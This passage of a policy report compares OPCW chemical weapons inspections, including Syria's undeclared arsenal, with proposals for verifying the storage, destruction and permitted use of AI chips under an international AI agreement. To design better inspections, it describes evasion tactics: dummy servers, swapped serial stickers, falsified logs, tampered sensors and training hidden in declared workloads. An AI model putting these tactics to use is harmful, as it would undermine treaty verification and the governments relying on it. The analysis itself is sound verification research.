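The U.S. Department of State prefers to try diplomacy before requesting a challenge inspection. An accusing government also has practical reasons for caution, because it has to know where to look, and a guilty state may look innocent if inspectors find nothing.

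### What Syria left out

By 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission had identified 18 incidents of likely or confirmed chemical weapons use in Syria, 13 involving chlorine, three sarin and two mustard agent.

The chlorine attacks do not by themselves show that Syria kept part of its old arsenal, because chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical. The sarin attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017 and Khan Shaykhun that April are much harder to explain, because they came more than a year after the last declared chemicals were gone. A joint OPCW-United Nations investigation found Syria responsible for the Khan Shaykhun attack.

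The aerial bombs that inspectors found in May 2026 included the type used in these two attacks, and the rockets included the type used at Ghouta in 2013, according to Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026). A matching design does not prove that the weapons came from the same batch, but it makes the Assad government's declaration much harder to defend.

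At the Security Council, Britain called the discovery further proof that Assad had tried to deceive other governments, according to UN News' *Syria*. But Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself".

The OPCW had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014, so it did not treat the destruction of the declared stock as proof that nothing else existed. By the end of 2023, Syria had amended its declaration 19 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities, five chemical warfare agents and a substantial quantity of munitions. Of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised, 19 were still open in May 2026. The OPCW said these involved large quantities of potentially undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

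One issue concerned a declared production facility where large storage containers held at least traces of a warfare agent that Syria said the facility had never produced. Finding a discrepancy like this is probably also the most that inspectors at a destruction plant could do to check whether a declaration is complete. If a sample contains an agent that the state never declared, they know the declaration is wrong, but they still don't know where the rest is.

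Syria could also slow the investigation without formally ending it. It refused a visa to the lead technical expert of the team examining its declaration, which was the main reason the OPCW could not hold a full round of consultations between April 2021 and October 2023.

The discoveries of May 2026 followed a change of government, as did the discovery of Libya's hidden shells. In both countries, inspectors had verified destruction while part of the arsenal remained hidden. Keeping more inspectors beside the declared weapons would probably not have exposed the hidden part.

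### The Novichok poisonings

In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. In August 2020 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was also poisoned with a Novichok.

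Britain blamed Russia for the Salisbury attack, and the United States calls the attack on Navalny a Russian assassination attempt. Russia denies responsibility for both and maintains that it has destroyed all its chemical weapons. In October 2021, the United States and 44 other countries put formal questions to Russia about the Navalny case under Article IX of the Convention. According to the U.S. Department of State, they complained a month later that Russia's reply had not addressed the questions.

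The State Department had already judged Russia's declaration incomplete in 2001, according to a 2004 GAO report. The department also thought Russia might know of a new generation of agents that could circumvent the Convention and evade Western detectors. Resident inspectors at the Gorny plant could not test that suspicion because the plant handled only blister agent.

If Russia carried out the poisonings, it may have kept undeclared agent, made more later or misused the small quantities that the treaty allows for research and protection. None of these would have required taking anything from a destruction plant. Poisonings also take so little agent that they are weak evidence of a large hidden arsenal. Even a kilogram would be one part in 40 million of Russia's declared stockpile.

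The accusations therefore challenge Russia's compliance with the ban without giving much reason to doubt that it destroyed the 40,000 tonnes it declared.

### Would periodic visits have given the same assurance?

If the OPCW had visited each destruction plant once a month and relied on seals, cameras and recorded process data in between, it would mainly have lost evidence from inside the plants. It would have known almost as much about undeclared weapons. Its evidence from the depots would also have been much the same, because inspectors visited the depots rather than staying at them.

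Recordings can make up for much of that loss if the cheating is repeated. If a plant runs ten hours a day for 26 days a month, visiting inspectors who review a random 5 per cent of those hours would watch 13 hours, with all the camera views side by side. The table assumes that each theft is visible only briefly, that the footage is genuine and that inspectors recognise a theft when they see one.

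| Invented pattern of theft | Chance that the review catches at least one theft |
|---|---|
| Once | 5 per cent |
| Every working day for one month | 74 per cent |
| Every working day for three months | 98 per cent |

Random review is likely to miss a single theft but catch the slow, repeated diversion that could add up to a military quantity. Inspectors would have a better chance of catching a single large theft by comparing the counts.

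These results depend on an unbroken recording. Pueblo's recorder kept only about a week of footage, but more storage could fix that. Camera failures are a harder problem, because no inspector would be there to take over. Either the plant would have to stop or the inspectors would have to accept a gap in the recording, and a state planning a theft could arrange for the camera to fail when the theft took place.

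With monthly visits, inspectors would also learn of a theft two weeks after it happened on average, and sometimes a month after. By then the state could have moved the weapon, and the plant might have disposed of the waste that inspectors wanted to sample.

In 2023 the OPCW used 2,572 inspector-days at the three destruction plants it inspected. Monthly three-day visits by four inspectors to each plant would have taken 432, about a sixth as many, not counting travel or any extra time for reviewing recordings.

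The OPCW never tried replacing continuous presence with periodic visits at a large plant, so there is no direct comparison. At the last American plants, monthly visits with good recordings would probably have given most of the same assurance against large diversions. They would have been a poorer substitute in the early years, when Russia and the United States both still had most of their weapons and each wanted prompt warning if the other cheated.

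### Were the inspectors in the right place?

Besides detecting theft early, resident inspectors could solve small problems before they became political ones. If a count was wrong, they could repeat it that day, and if a laboratory result looked odd, they could ask for another sample while the liquid was still there. A visiting team that found the same problem three weeks later might have only conflicting records, which a rival government could easily treat as evidence of cheating.

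It is harder to show how much confidence continuous presence created between Russia and the United States. Both countries kept destroying their weapons during serious political disputes, but they had other reasons to do so, including the danger of storing old munitions.

The main argument against resident teams is that they spent their time where states were least likely to cheat. By the end of 2003, 965 of the OPCW's nearly 1,600 inspections had been at military sites, although GAO noted that some commercial sites might pose a greater proliferation threat. In 2023 the three destruction plants still took 44 per cent of all inspector-days, more than the 196 industrial inspections took in total.

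A government that wanted to keep a hundred shells could leave them off its declaration, as Libya did, which was easier than stealing them from a closely watched plant.

But cheating at the plants may have been unlikely partly because inspectors were there. Without them, a government that had declared its whole stockpile could have changed its mind and taken some back. A plant employee or a criminal group, who could not alter a national declaration, might also have stolen a shell from the line.

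Moving inspectors to the chemical industry might not have exposed more hidden weapons either. Replacing the resident teams with the monthly visits described above would have freed about 2,140 inspector-days in 2023, enough for nearly 190 more industrial inspections. Those inspections would have made the OPCW more likely to catch a factory making banned chemicals, but routine visits to declared factories would not have led inspectors to the bombs and rockets hidden in Syria. To find those, the OPCW needed access to undeclared sites and to people who knew what Syria had left out of its declaration, and Assad's government controlled both.

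## How would the model apply to storing or destroying AI chips?

AI chips are specialised processors, such as data-centre GPUs, that companies use to train and run AI models. A resident team of inspectors could probably verify the destruction of 100,000 chips in under a month, using much the same sequence of checks as inspectors use at a chemical weapons destruction plant. Inspectors would usually need to visit stored chips only a few times a year, but more often if the owner could start using them again before the next visit. No government has agreed to either arrangement, and the published proposals leave most of the details undecided.

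### What the proposals cover

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone building AI far more capable than people until it is safe to do so. The treaty would ban large training runs and require nearly all AI chips to be kept in declared, inspected facilities. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

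The draft applies to any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $31,000 each in 2025. States would have 120 days to find these groups, list them and move them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are, and private owners would keep their chips.

Most chips would keep running under supervision. But if inspectors could not be sure how some chips were being used, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors or an approved instrument would continually verify that they stayed off. Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction. No state could destroy chips without oversight, but the draft leaves the method to an annex that nobody has written.

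Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips and decided against it. Destruction would lengthen the "breakout time", which is how long a group that broke the agreement would need to build a superintelligence. If the chips and their supply chain were both gone, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. But Scher and colleagues think inspectors can verify how chips are used, so they doubt the extra time is worth losing everything the chips can do. If inspectors can't reliably check running chips, switching them off or destroying them becomes more attractive.

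Other proposals give little attention to storing or destroying chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found that only the 2025 draft would consolidate chips in monitored facilities. Their list of policies omits destroying chips, although they mention dismantling hidden data centres once they are found. They treat shutting down a site completely as a last resort.

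Destroying chips would also achieve little if factories soon replaced them. The Chemical Weapons Convention dealt with this problem by requiring states to destroy or convert their chemical weapons factories. The 2025 draft would let monitored chip factories keep working, but its governing council, initially made up of the United States and China, could cap their output.

### The destruction sequence

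Inspectors could follow a server from its owner's register to the shredder in six steps.

| Step | What inspectors would check | What they could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Serial numbers against sales records | Chips the owner left out |
| Transport | Seals on the crates | Removal on the road |
| Arrival | Number of servers and their serial numbers | Missing servers |
| Testing | Whether the chips are genuine and work | Dummies |
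| Destruction | Whether every tested chip enters the shredder | Theft at the last moment |
| Residue | Size and weight of the fragments | Chips or memory that survived |

For the declaration, the 2025 draft requires a register of each chip's location and type, with serial numbers where available, updated at least every 90 days. Ideally the register would list separate numbers for the server, board and chip, including any identifier stored in the chip, because a printed label is easy to move.

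Under the OPCW's Part IV(A), states also had to declare chemical weapons they had transferred or received since 1946 if the amount exceeded one tonne per chemical in a year. A chip agreement could similarly require a history of purchases and sales. Inspectors could check that history against the manufacturers' records. The OPCW mostly lacked such an independent check because governments had controlled the production of their own weapons.

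These records already show which companies own most leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million such chips worldwide to their owners. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

The draft requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval for transporting chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) also proposes a chain of custody for newly made chips, in which firms document each transfer and period of storage. The same records would help inspectors follow older chips to a destruction plant.

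### Why a count is not enough

Counting servers and reading their labels would not show that the chips inside were real. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China, according to the Justice Department press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The alleged scheme included deceiving people who came to count the servers.

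In August 2025 the compliance team of Super Micro, an American server manufacturer, counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. If they are right, and each server should have held eight chips, nearly 17,000 chips were missing even though the number of servers was correct.

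The indictment also describes a December 2025 recording of people using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the day before a US government inspection. They were moving the stickers from genuine servers to dummies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026). One defendant, the broker Willy Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

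Inspectors could expose this kind of deception by switching the servers on. They would read the identifiers stored in the chips and run a calculation that only genuine chips of that type could finish in the time allowed. They would need to cut the test bench off from outside networks so that a real server elsewhere couldn't do the calculation for a dummy. They would also have to keep each server in view until it was destroyed, or workers could swap it after the test.

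It makes more sense to test every server than to save time by testing only a sample, since they all have to pass through the plant anyway. Suppose a state delivers 12,500 servers, of which 125 are dummies. Inspectors would have to test about 295 chosen at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only three were dummies, they would have to test about 7,900 to have the same chance. Even three missing eight-chip servers would hold 24 chips, enough to exceed the draft's limit for an unmonitored group.

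Broken chips are harder to verify because they fail the test whether or not they are the chips in the register. A state could keep good chips and deliver scrap in their place. Inspectors could X-ray some of the failed chips or cut them open to check that they are genuine, and they could look for an unusual failure rate. For example, if 2 per cent of similar chips normally fail but a state claims that 6 per cent of its 100,000 have failed, the state would have to explain about 4,000 extra failures.

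### What counts as a destroyed chip?

The Convention's definition of destruction has one part for the chemical and another for the munition. A similar definition for AI chips could require breaking up the processor and its memory in an essentially irreversible way, so that nobody can repair or reuse either, and making the board unable to run AI chips.

An AI chip is usually a package containing a processor and several stacks of fast memory. The package sits on a board that supplies power and connects it to other chips, and a typical server holds eight packages. A destruction method that damages only one of these parts may leave others usable.

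Shredding, grinding or melting a chip's package would meet the definition of destruction if inspectors could confirm that no working part survived. Memory stacks are only about a centimetre across, so a rule for shredders would probably have to limit fragments to a few millimetres. Disabling a chip through software would not be enough, because somebody might find a way to restore it. Drilling through the board would not be enough either, because a skilled repair workshop could move an undamaged package to a new board.

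The memory needs its own rule because it is valuable even without the processor. Only three companies make this type of memory, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, so salvaged stacks could help someone build chips outside the register. The 2025 draft bans salvaging or reselling components from decommissioned chips unless the technical body authorises it.

Some parts of the server, such as steel cases and fans, could still be recycled because they would be of little help to somebody building a secret data centre. The switches that let chips exchange data at high speed should be destroyed with the chips, because a large training run depends on them.

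Unlike the memory beside the processor, storage drives keep their contents when the power is off, and they may hold AI models, customers' files or records of what the chips were doing. An owner would want to erase the drives before handing them over, while inspectors might want to keep records that could show a banned training run. The OPCW faced a similar conflict over evidence in Syria. The two sides would need to agree on what to copy or seal before anything was destroyed.

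Inspectors would check the waste for surviving pieces, but they could not count the chips very accurately by weighing it. If each chip and its board weigh 1 kg and the plant's scale is off by 0.1 per cent, the error after 100,000 chips would be 100 kg, equal to 100 chips with their boards. Counting chips as they enter the shredder would be much more reliable, but it requires somebody, or at least a trustworthy camera, to be there.

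### Where chips are easier, and where they are harder

Chips would be much easier to destroy than nerve agent. They are separate, numbered objects, so inspectors can account for them one at a time instead of estimating the volume of liquid in a tank. They do not leak or explode, so inspectors could stand near the shredder with ordinary protection against dust and noise. The waste would be electronic scrap rather than thousands of tonnes of hydrolysate.

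Serial numbers would also remain useful after destruction. If an inspector later found a working chip whose number appeared on a destruction certificate, that would be strong evidence of cheating or a serious error. A cheat who tried to alter the number would have to change it in the chip as well as on the label.

Other features make chips harder to control. At 2025 prices, the chips in one eight-chip server cost about $250,000, and the server can go through an ordinary door on a trolley. A worker might have little use for a stolen mustard shell but could sell a stolen server. The buyer could use it for lawful work, so anyone who saw it running might not suspect it was stolen.

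Private companies also own most AI chips, whereas states owned the declared chemical weapons and often wanted to get rid of them. Buying the 100,000 chips in the example at the same price would cost about $3.1 billion. Scher and colleagues note that the US government could take private property for public use only if it paid compensation. Disputes over compensation could therefore delay destruction even when the shredders were ready.

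Resident inspectors would have as much trouble finding undeclared chips as they had finding undeclared weapons. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) examined ten ways to detect banned training or data centres, including site inspections, satellites and energy monitoring, and concluded that no single method was foolproof. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also warns that checks on monitored chips cannot reach small, secret data centres.

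Stored chips may be even harder to find than running ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, mainly by their cooling equipment. A warehouse of switched-off servers needs very little cooling or electricity, so satellites and power records probably wouldn't identify it. The chips could not train anything while in storage, but the state would have a secret reserve.

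### Destruction takes weeks, storage takes years

The figures in this example are invented. A state agrees to give up 100,000 chips in 12,500 eight-chip servers, and a plant can destroy 500 servers a day. Destroying them all takes 25 days, or 175 inspector-days for seven resident inspectors. If the state stores the chips instead, inspectors can live at the storage site or visit it.

| Option | Calculation | Inspector-days |
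|---|---|---|
| Destroy the chips with inspectors present | 7 people × 25 days | 175 in total |
| Watch the store around the clock | 2 posts × 2 people × 365 days | 1,460 a year |
| Visit the store | 4 visits × 5 days × 4 people | 80 a year |

The plant would have to process a server every 72 seconds during a ten-hour day. If each test took half an hour, the plant would need 25 test benches. At roughly 1 kW per chip, the servers on the benches would draw about 200 kW. Of the seven inspectors, two could check arrivals, two supervise the tests, two watch the shredder and its waste, and one keep the records.

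Even if the team arrived a week early to inspect the equipment, the total would be 224 inspector-days, compared with the roughly 5,100 that the average chemical weapons destruction facility needed. At about €5,000 per inspector-day, the higher estimate of the OPCW's costs, the original 175 inspector-days would cost €875,000, roughly the price of the chips in three or four servers.

The round-the-clock option assumes 12-hour shifts, so four inspectors would be near the store at any time. It would use more inspector time in 44 days than the whole destruction campaign would, while four visits a year would take more than two years to use as much.

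Storage could easily last that long. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop security features that let inspectors monitor chips remotely with confidence. A state might store its chips until then. Over that period, visits would take 160 to 400 inspector-days, while a resident team would take 2,920 to 7,300.

Inspectors could do a useful check of a well-organised chip store in a five-day visit. Part IV(A) required states to arrange stored chemical weapons so that inspectors had ready access to them. If a chip store kept servers in sealed containers of 50, inspectors would examine 250 seals instead of reading 12,500 labels. They could then open containers at random and test 295 servers, which would take about six hours on 25 benches.

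By testing that sample, inspectors would probably discover if 125 servers had been replaced, but would have only about a 7 per cent chance of discovering if three had. The seals would therefore have to deter small thefts. If a seal were broken, inspectors would know which container to search and could test all 50 servers in it.

The Convention has inspectors visit storage sites but stay at destruction sites while the work is under way, and this division suits chips for the same reason it suits chemical weapons. If inspectors can tell real servers from dummies, a later count can reveal that a server is missing from storage, but not that workers diverted one instead of shredding it. Continuous presence also costs less for destruction than for storage because inspectors can leave once the destruction is finished.

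### When would stored chips need more than visits?

Discovering a theft three months later may be too late if somebody has already used the chips. Recovering them would not undo any training done on them, and the trained model can be copied. How often inspectors should visit therefore depends on how quickly somebody could use stolen chips for something forbidden.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, their proposed limit for a training run. Other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set limits as high as 10²⁷. The table applies the same rate to larger groups of chips. It leaves out installation time and assumes that large groups work as efficiently as small ones, so real times would be longer.

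| Stolen chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 117 days |

If inspectors visited every three months, they would discover a theft before anyone could reach the higher limit, even if all 100,000 chips were stolen. But someone who stole only 16 servers just after a visit could reach the lower limit of 10²⁴ operations by the time the next visit was due. Scher and colleagues set their limit below the level they consider dangerous, so crossing it would not necessarily mean disaster, but other governments would have missed their chance to prevent the violation.

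Where the chips are kept also matters, because servers still in their racks, with power and cooling connected, might be running again within minutes. This helps explain why the 2025 draft requires continual verification of chips that an owner has switched off. A meter on the main power supply could provide much of this verification. A thousand running chips would draw about 1 MW, which would be easy to notice at a site that should be idle, but three servers together drawing about 24 kW might be mistaken for lighting or ventilation.

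Making crated servers slower to return to use may be cheaper than stationing inspectors beside them. The state could keep the networking equipment in another country or put the storage site far from any building with enough power and cooling to run the servers. It could also accept door sensors that immediately alert the inspectorate. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors be able to reach any declared group of chips within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, so a team on call could often investigate an alarm within a day or so.

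If a day is still too long, inspectors could live at the store and concentrate on the exits. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by letting inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving certain former missile factories. Staffing one gate post around the clock would take half as many inspector-days as the two posts in the example.

A resident team would make most sense at a large store close to a working data centre, particularly if other governments doubted that the owner would stay in the agreement. If the owner sent soldiers to collect the chips, the inspectors could not stop them and could only warn other governments sooner. That would help if those governments were ready to respond within hours. If they were not, destroying the chips would give more protection than watching them, because the owner would have to obtain new ones before it could break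 the agreement.

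## Could resident inspectors verify that running chips are used only as permitted?

Resident inspectors could verify what equipment a data centre contains and whether anyone has tampered with it, but they could not see what the equipment was computing. A server training a banned model looks much the same as one answering customers' questions. The chemical weapons model therefore fits worst at permitted-use sites, where chips may run only for purposes that an agreement allows.

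Each shell destroyed also brought a destruction plant closer to finishing its work. The process left scrap metal and hydrolysate for inspectors to examine, and they could leave once the last shell was gone. A data centre owner who follows the rules for a year still has the chips and could break the rules the next day, so inspectors would have to stay for as long as the agreement lasted and the chips worked.

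A violation could also be very quick. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval for training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. By their figures, 16 H100s take about a week to reach the approval limit. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would reach it in less than two minutes. An inspector could be in the building throughout the run and not notice it.

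### What inspectors could check in person

Most of the checks Wasil and colleagues list for data centre inspectors are physical. Inspectors would compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, confirm that the site uses only approved chips, estimate its total computing power and look for signs of tampering. Inspectors might be present at some sites at all times to catch violations such as interference with the hardware. But to detect a banned training run, they would probably need chips that keep activity logs, and an operator might falsify the logs.

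Resident inspectors would be most useful for things that happen every day, such as repairs. If 5 per cent of a site's 100,000 chips failed each year (an invented figure), staff would replace nearly 14 a day, and each replacement is a chance to take out a working chip or bring in an undeclared one. A resident team could check every replacement. A team that visited four times a year would face about 1,250 replacements each time, with little besides the operator's records to explain them.

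Inspectors could also check the building. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the designs of nuclear facilities, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure there are no hidden rooms or pipes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests similar checks for data centres, in case an operator hides extra servers.

Checking cables may be the most promising job for inspectors. With the methods of 2025, training a large model required chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one did. Scher and colleagues point out that limiting chips to slow connections would therefore let them run existing models but not train large new ones. An inspector can check this limit by following the cables. The limit might not work for long, because developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters. It also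 would not prevent banned uses of a finished model.

Resident inspectors would also get to know the staff. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), one of the men charged with conspiring to smuggle servers to China allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. That trick is more likely to fool visiting inspectors than a team that sees the same people every day.

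Baker and colleagues recommend regular in-person contact between inspectors and employees, so that employees can report violations. Resident inspectors would be well placed for this. But at chemical weapons destruction facilities, a government representative sits in on interviews, and few employees would accuse their employer in that setting, so inspections of AI chips would need different interview rules.

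### What needs evidence about the computation

Baker and colleagues break verification into four tasks. The table turns each into a question and suggests what residents could contribute.

| Question | What residents could do | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chips really do the declared work? | Guard the computers that repeat part of it | Repeated calculations, network records |
| Was the declared work allowed? | Review code and data on site | Tests of the models |
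| Did the same chips also do undeclared work? | Check chips, cables and sensors | Power readings, network records |
| Are there undeclared chips elsewhere? | Very little | Sales records, whistleblowers, intelligence |

Inspectors could check that an operator did the work it declared by repeating random parts of it on computers they trust and seeing whether the results roughly match. Suppose an operator divides its work into 10,000 equal segments and misreports 100 of them. Inspectors would have to repeat about 295 segments to have a 95 per cent chance of including a misreported one. That is about 3 per cent of the work, so a site with 100,000 chips would need about 3,000 trusted ones to keep up. If the operator instead recorded a million smaller segments and misreported the same share, repeating about 300 would still be enough, and that would take only about 30 trusted chips. But an operator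 might be able to fake results that pass this check, so inspectors would need further tests.

Inspectors could look for undeclared work by comparing the site's power use with what the declared work should need. Like the mass balance at a chemical plant, this check would miss amounts within the measurement error. If inspectors can account for the work of 100,000 H100s to within 2 per cent, an operator could conceal the work of 2,000. Those 2,000 chips would need about 16 years to reach 10²⁷ operations, the highest limit in the published proposals, but only six days to reach 10²⁴. Power readings could therefore enforce a high limit fairly well, but would not be enough by themselves to enforce a low one. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, where errors of this size matter less.

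*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world. The inspecting side would record the time and a short digital fingerprint of all the traffic, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work matched these records. The method does not address whether the declared work was allowed. It would also miss results that somebody carried out of the building on a drive, so it would help to have inspectors at the door.

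*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws. The recordings include periods of training hidden in work declared as running a finished model, which is the kind of deception inspectors would have to detect. A real site would be a harder test because it has thousands of chips and an operator who can adjust the workload to look permitted.

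Even with perfect records, someone would still have to decide which uses to allow. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for such use to matter much, but they expected monitoring to become harder, and perhaps impossible, as models improved.

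### Why rely mainly on instruments?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use but describes it as labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The OPCW's record shows that inspectors can stay at a few sites continuously, but the objection still holds for the chips themselves, because six people cannot follow what 100,000 processors are doing. Instruments can monitor every chip at once and record events that last only two minutes.

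Baker and colleagues rely on six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Inspectors have a supporting role, which includes opening a random sample of sealed enclosures to look for tampering, but a resident inspection team is not one of the six layers. Security cameras and searches for hidden data centres are only supplements.

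Other proposals give inspectors a larger role. Koopmanschap and Barten found on-site inspectors in seven of the eight proposals they compared, usually alongside technical methods. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be physically present and give written approval before any training run above 10²² operations, and either side could refuse. People are better suited to reviewing a run in advance than to watching it, because they can read code and ask questions before anything irreversible happens.

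The main argument against relying on instruments today is that nobody has built and tested a complete set. Security features in existing chips have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in related Intel and AMD technologies. Baker and colleagues expect that, without substantial progress, operators could get around the technical layers. Scher and colleagues conclude that, until the technology matures, chips would probably need to be either monitored continuously on site or turned off.

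In the meantime, inspectors could check imperfect instruments for tampering. Suppose a site has 12,500 eight-chip servers and the operator secretly alters the sensors on 125 of them. The 1,000 chips in those servers could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. If resident inspectors open 20 servers a day at random, they have a 91 per cent chance of examining an altered one in that time, and they take only 0.16 per cent of the servers out of service each day. Inspectors who came every three months would usually arrive too late. The calculation assumes that the residents recognise the alteration and that the operator cannot predict which servers they will open.

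In late 2026, governments were still working on much simpler forms of cooperation than resident inspection. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that a US-Chinese mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operational in mid-November. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, reported that American companies had promised the White House that they would hire external auditors by the end of December. Hiring an auditor to check a company's own models falls far short of having a foreign inspector live beside its data centre.

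Researchers from the US and China are at least discussing verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could let the two governments cooperate on more cross-border risks by giving each more confidence that the other is keeping its promises.

### Three chemical weapons rules at a data centre

Inspectors at chemical weapons plants could use the operator's readings if they could check that these were genuine. Under the same rule, inspectors at data centres would need much less equipment of their own, because operators normally keep records of power use, network traffic and computing jobs. An operator who wanted to hide a job would have to alter several records so that they still agreed. Inspectors could make this harder by installing their own meter on the main power supply. They should also have the right to see records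 from before they noticed a problem, since a finished computation may leave no other trace.

Each side at a chemical weapons plant could also have the other's instruments tested. Baker and colleagues propose something similar for monitoring devices. Both sides would agree on a simple, open design, and the operator could scan the devices and take apart a random sample to look for hidden spying functions. The inspecting side would protect the devices with tamper-evident enclosures and later open some of the enclosures. Testing these devices is harder than testing a pressure gauge, because a computer chip can contain functions that normal use doesn't reveal.

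The OPCW tested laboratories by giving them mixtures whose contents it already knew. Inspectors at a data centre could test their sensors in a similar way by having staff run a known job, such as a short training run disguised as ordinary customer traffic. If the sensors missed it, the inspectors would know not to rely on them.

The rule that site agreements come first is harder to apply. Most data centres covered by a new treaty would already be running, so the transitional arrangements for plants already operating in 1997 are a better model than the OPCW's normal timetable. A data centre could start with a temporary agreement that covered access, existing sensors and a right to seal equipment, and replace it within a fixed time.

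Delay at chemical weapons plants held up destruction that other governments wanted. At a data centre, however, delay would cost the operator money if the chips had to stay off until inspectors could verify their use. If 100,000 chips cost $3.1 billion and last five years, each idle day wastes about $1.7 million of their value. The operator would have good reason to settle quickly, provided its government was willing to enforce the shutdown.

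The agreement should also cover what happens if inspectors leave, because a treaty meant to last for decades will probably face a war, an epidemic or a diplomatic crisis. After OPCW inspectors left Libya in 2011, they could return and count the remaining mustard agent. A similar count of chips could confirm that none were missing, but not what they had computed while inspectors were away. The safest rule would be to switch the chips off until the team returned, with a power meter outside the country's control to confirm that they stayed off.

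### Trade secrets and model weights

Data centre operators have a stronger objection to foreign inspectors than operators of chemical weapons destruction plants did. A foreign government could gain little from learning how a plant burned mustard agent, but a great deal from copying an AI model. The essential part of a model is its weights, the numbers set during training. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The copy works as well as the original, and the owner may not notice the theft.

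Resident inspectors might make this risk worse. Over months they would learn the building's layout, its routines and which employees were short of money. If they had the same immunities as OPCW inspectors, an operator would worry about what their coded messages contained. A data centre agreement might have to replace free communication with short reports in a fixed format, though this would make it harder for inspectors to report something unexpected.

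One reply is to give inspectors less information. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could have enough access to rule out a banned training run without seeing exactly what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues would have them examine code and data under supervision, with a record of everything they opened, and would forbid them to remove storage devices or data. But their draft treaty would also let its technical body request copies of the model during and after a monitored run, which a company might refuse even if it accepted the inspectors.

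Baker and colleagues propose a more technical answer, a small "trusted cluster" that the two sides secure together. The inspecting side supplies and runs the computers, while the operator controls the room around them and limits what can leave. The computers run the agreed tests on the operator's model and data, and only a short result comes out. Another option is a chip security feature that runs an approved program on encrypted data without showing the data to either side, but its track record so far is weak.

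Limiting the output protects the weights very well. A pass-or-fail result is one bit, so 1,000 tests a day would release only about 46 kilobytes a year. At that rate, copying a terabyte would take around 22 million years. Smaller secrets are less well protected, because 46 kilobytes could hold perhaps 20 pages of text, and a valuable training method might fit on one. The operator would therefore want to approve the tests in advance, but an operator who knows the exact tests can prepare for them. The two sides could agree on the types of test and let inspectors choose the specific examples.

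Military and intelligence data centres would be the hardest cases. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. They acknowledge that states might see the different treatment as unfair. It could also leave checks weakest where a government could most easily hide a banned project. A government could avoid the problem at military sites that need few AI chips by keeping them below the size that requires monitoring.

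### Fifty sites with six inspectors

The following example is invented. An agreement covers 50 data centres, and six inspectors are present at each one every day of the year. That takes:

50 × 6 × 365 = 109,500 inspector-days a year

The OPCW reported 236,150 inspector-days at destruction plants over 26 years. The 50 data centres would use as many in about 26 months.

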